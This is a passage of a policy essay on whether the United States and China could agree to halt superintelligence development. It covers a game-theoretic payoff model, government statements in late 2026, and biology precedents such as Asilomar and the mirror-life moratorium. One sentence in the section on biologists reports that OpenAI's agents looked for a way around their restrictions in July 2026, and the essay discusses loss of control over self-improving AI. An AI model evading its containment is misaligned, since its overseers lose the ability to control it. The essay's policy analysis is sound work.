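Let *p* be a country's chance of winning, *s* its chance of keeping control if it wins, and *s′* the same chance for its rival. Both *s* and *s′* are 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that pauses. The country's expected payoff is:

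*p* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

Suppose that the two countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. With the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine, a country that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. Its payoffs depend on how bad a loss of control would be:

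| The country | Its rival | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

If *C* is 1, the critics are right. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28, although both would have got 0.50 by pausing. If *C* is 4, each country does best by doing the same as the other. If *C* is 10, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does. Pausing becomes the best reply to a pause when *C* reaches about 1.6, and the best reply to a race as well when *C* reaches about 8.9.

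Between those two values, a halt depends on trust. A country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause when *C* is 4, or at least 79% likely when *C* is 2. Chip inspections could therefore make a halt possible between governments that are only moderately afraid of AI, by giving each better grounds for believing that the other has stopped.

The outcome can differ when one country is ahead. Suppose the leading country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, and the follower does best to race whatever the leader does. In this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", a cautious leader could lose the race to a reckless follower.

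Two changes would make pausing attractive at a lower *C*. If winning mattered less, with *W* at 0.7 instead of 1, the two turning points for equal rivals would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubled, so that racing gave less assurance of victory, they would fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence could make winning matter less, provided each country believed the other would honour it.

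Leaders' decisions depend more on how great they believe the danger is than on the true value of *C*. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is weak evidence for the conclusion they need, because a government can found a testing institute without thinking that a loss of control would be several times as bad as victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that conditions for a halt currently look limited.

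Whether leaders would pause also depends on how risky they think racing is. If they accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's view and put that risk at 95%, pausing would be the best response to a pause even if *C* were zero. A leader who thinks there is no risk has no reason to pause, whatever the value of *C*.

The model also makes a halt look more attractive than it would be, because a country that "pauses" can still win. Pausing in the model in effect means developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, which assumes that somebody finds the missing knowledge. Under a real halt, a country that stopped would have no chance of winning. By the same formula, stopping while its rival races would give it −0.15*C*, and joining the race would give it 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Joining is always better, however bad a catastrophe would be, because somebody builds superintelligence at a 15% risk either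 way.

Fear of catastrophe could therefore keep both countries in a halt they had joined together, but it would not lead either to stop alone unless joining the race made catastrophe more likely. Joining probably would, because a close race leaves less time for precautions, but the model omits this effect. It also omits the main alternative to a halt, careful development under strict rules. Roussel and colleagues expect that this option, if added, would be the rational choice in certain circumstances.

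### Where governments stood in late 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a halt. In September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...". His tone had softened by November, when he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's report "Trump warns against robust regulations...".

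His administration objects particularly to international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by such bodies to assert central control over AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reports that China wants the UN to play the central role. MIRI's draft agreement might partly avoid this dispute, since the American and Chinese governments would run it themselves, but this administration would still find its inspectors and technical body hard to accept.

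The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened American officials into opening a dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington on 24 September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two leaders had adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the dialogue's purpose is less ambitious than its name suggests. The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that experts saw no breakthrough.

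An incident channel resembles the secure lines between officials in the early stages of MIRI's plan. But governments can want such a channel without intending to slow down. Earlier in the year the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and both countries could do that while racing each other. China's ambassador to Washington seemed open to a wider discussion and wanted the two sides to "check brakes before setting off", AI Safety in China reports.

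Even leaders who wanted a halt would face practical difficulties. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that earlier dialogues failed, but he thinks one between Trump and Xi could be different. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), neither government has an institution that combines the skill to test AI models with authority over national security. Negotiators would need that skill and authority to agree on a training limit and then check that the other side was keeping to it.

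China's public statements sound more favourable to control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them. In July, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. In September, TC260, the body that sets China's AI standards, warned that AI was showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people might not be able to anticipate or control the result. In 2023, China's UN ambassador called for humanity to be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. According to AI Safety in China, a senior Chinese legal scholar has proposed giving the central government power to pause AI that threatens human existence.

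MIRI describes these as signs that China is willing to engage. They undermine the claim that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger, but they are much weaker evidence that China would stop developing AI. None of the official statements commits China to limiting its own development, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that restrain the country ahead. Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who has spoken most plainly about extinction, signed the 2023 pause letter, but he does not set government policy.

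Sceptics give more weight to what China does. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes China and the United States as racing to build more powerful models while expressing concern about them. Sullivan does not think China is ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", which would require less of it than a halt, though he expects some diplomacy eventually. The United States should also be judged by what it does, since its companies have called for a slowdown while continuing to train new models.

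Other countries were more eager to act. During the UN General Assembly's opening week in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The secretary-general, António Guterres, used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute and is one of Roussel's co-authors, welcomed the speeches but asked for practical measures, including a halt to AI that improves itself. The governments calling for control can build support for an agreement, but most have no frontier developers to restrain.

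Britain made a more definite proposal on 30 November, when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

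All four parts of the Manchester Compact allow AI development to continue, so it is not a halt. A strict rule on human oversight could limit self-improving AI, but the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either country could weaken or refuse it. The compact would do more to close the adoption gap, by spreading checks and disclosure to countries that lack them. It could also give governments practice in sharing the kind of information they would need to enforce a halt.

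### When biologists stopped

Biologists have stopped research several times because they did not understand its dangers. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory, survive in the human gut and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

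The halt lasted about seven months. The scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 still did not know how dangerous the work was, but they agreed on precautions against a wide range of possible dangers. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the scientists it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experiments showed less danger than people had feared.

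This history gives some support to people who prefer enforced rules, because biologists resumed work before they had filled the gap in their knowledge. They could because they trusted their containment. A weakened bacterium cannot look for a way around its restrictions, but OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. AI developers would need containment that also works against a system more capable than its designers.

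The next halt concerned gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for, but critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. After a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House suspended funding in October 2014 for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Estimates of the risk differed enormously. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory could cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, thought such an accident should happen less than once in billions of years.

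The suspension stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a framework under which experts would review the riskiest proposals before it funded them. Officials had commissioned a long study of the risks, but scientists still disagreed about how large the risks were. Funding could resume because the government had a procedure for deciding what to fund, much as the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end once a department had staff and rules. The procedure did not settle the dispute for long, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new stop to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a replacement policy was ready.

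The call not to build mirror life is closer to what MIRI wants. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops. Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror cells.

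They asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for them, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. So the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to proceed, and the stop has no fixed end. Research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs, could continue. But the call has no legal force, and nobody yet knows how well it will hold. The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so few people have had to give up anything they could build.

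### Why AI would be harder to stop, and easier to inspect

Biologists had far less money at stake. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, after the stop had ended, and nobody earns a living from mirror bacteria. A halt to AI would hurt some of the world's most valuable companies, their investors and many customers. Berg and his colleagues also stopped their own experiments when they asked others to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a coordinated slowdown in 2026, but the Center for American Progress notes that neither began a formal pause to bring it about.

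Only a few companies can now train frontier AI, so fewer parties may need to agree to a halt than in 1974, when biologists paused some experiments that joined DNA. But most biologists depended on public grants, so a handful of funders could make them comply. AI companies raise their own money, and they work in rival countries whose armed forces want the technology. The American suspension of funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 did not bind foreign laboratories or privately funded research.

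Military rivalry is the greatest difficulty. At about the time Berg's group asked for restraint, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that later used genetic engineering to develop weapons. The Soviet government had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty provided no inspectors, and the programme continued for nearly two decades. Scientists' voluntary restraint did not stop a government that saw a military advantage in the research.

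Inspectors would have a much better chance of catching a Soviet-style deception in AI than in biology, because frontier training needs large clusters of chips. A dangerous virus fits in a freezer, and a weapons laboratory can look much like one that makes vaccines. The advantage would last until better training methods shrink the clusters.
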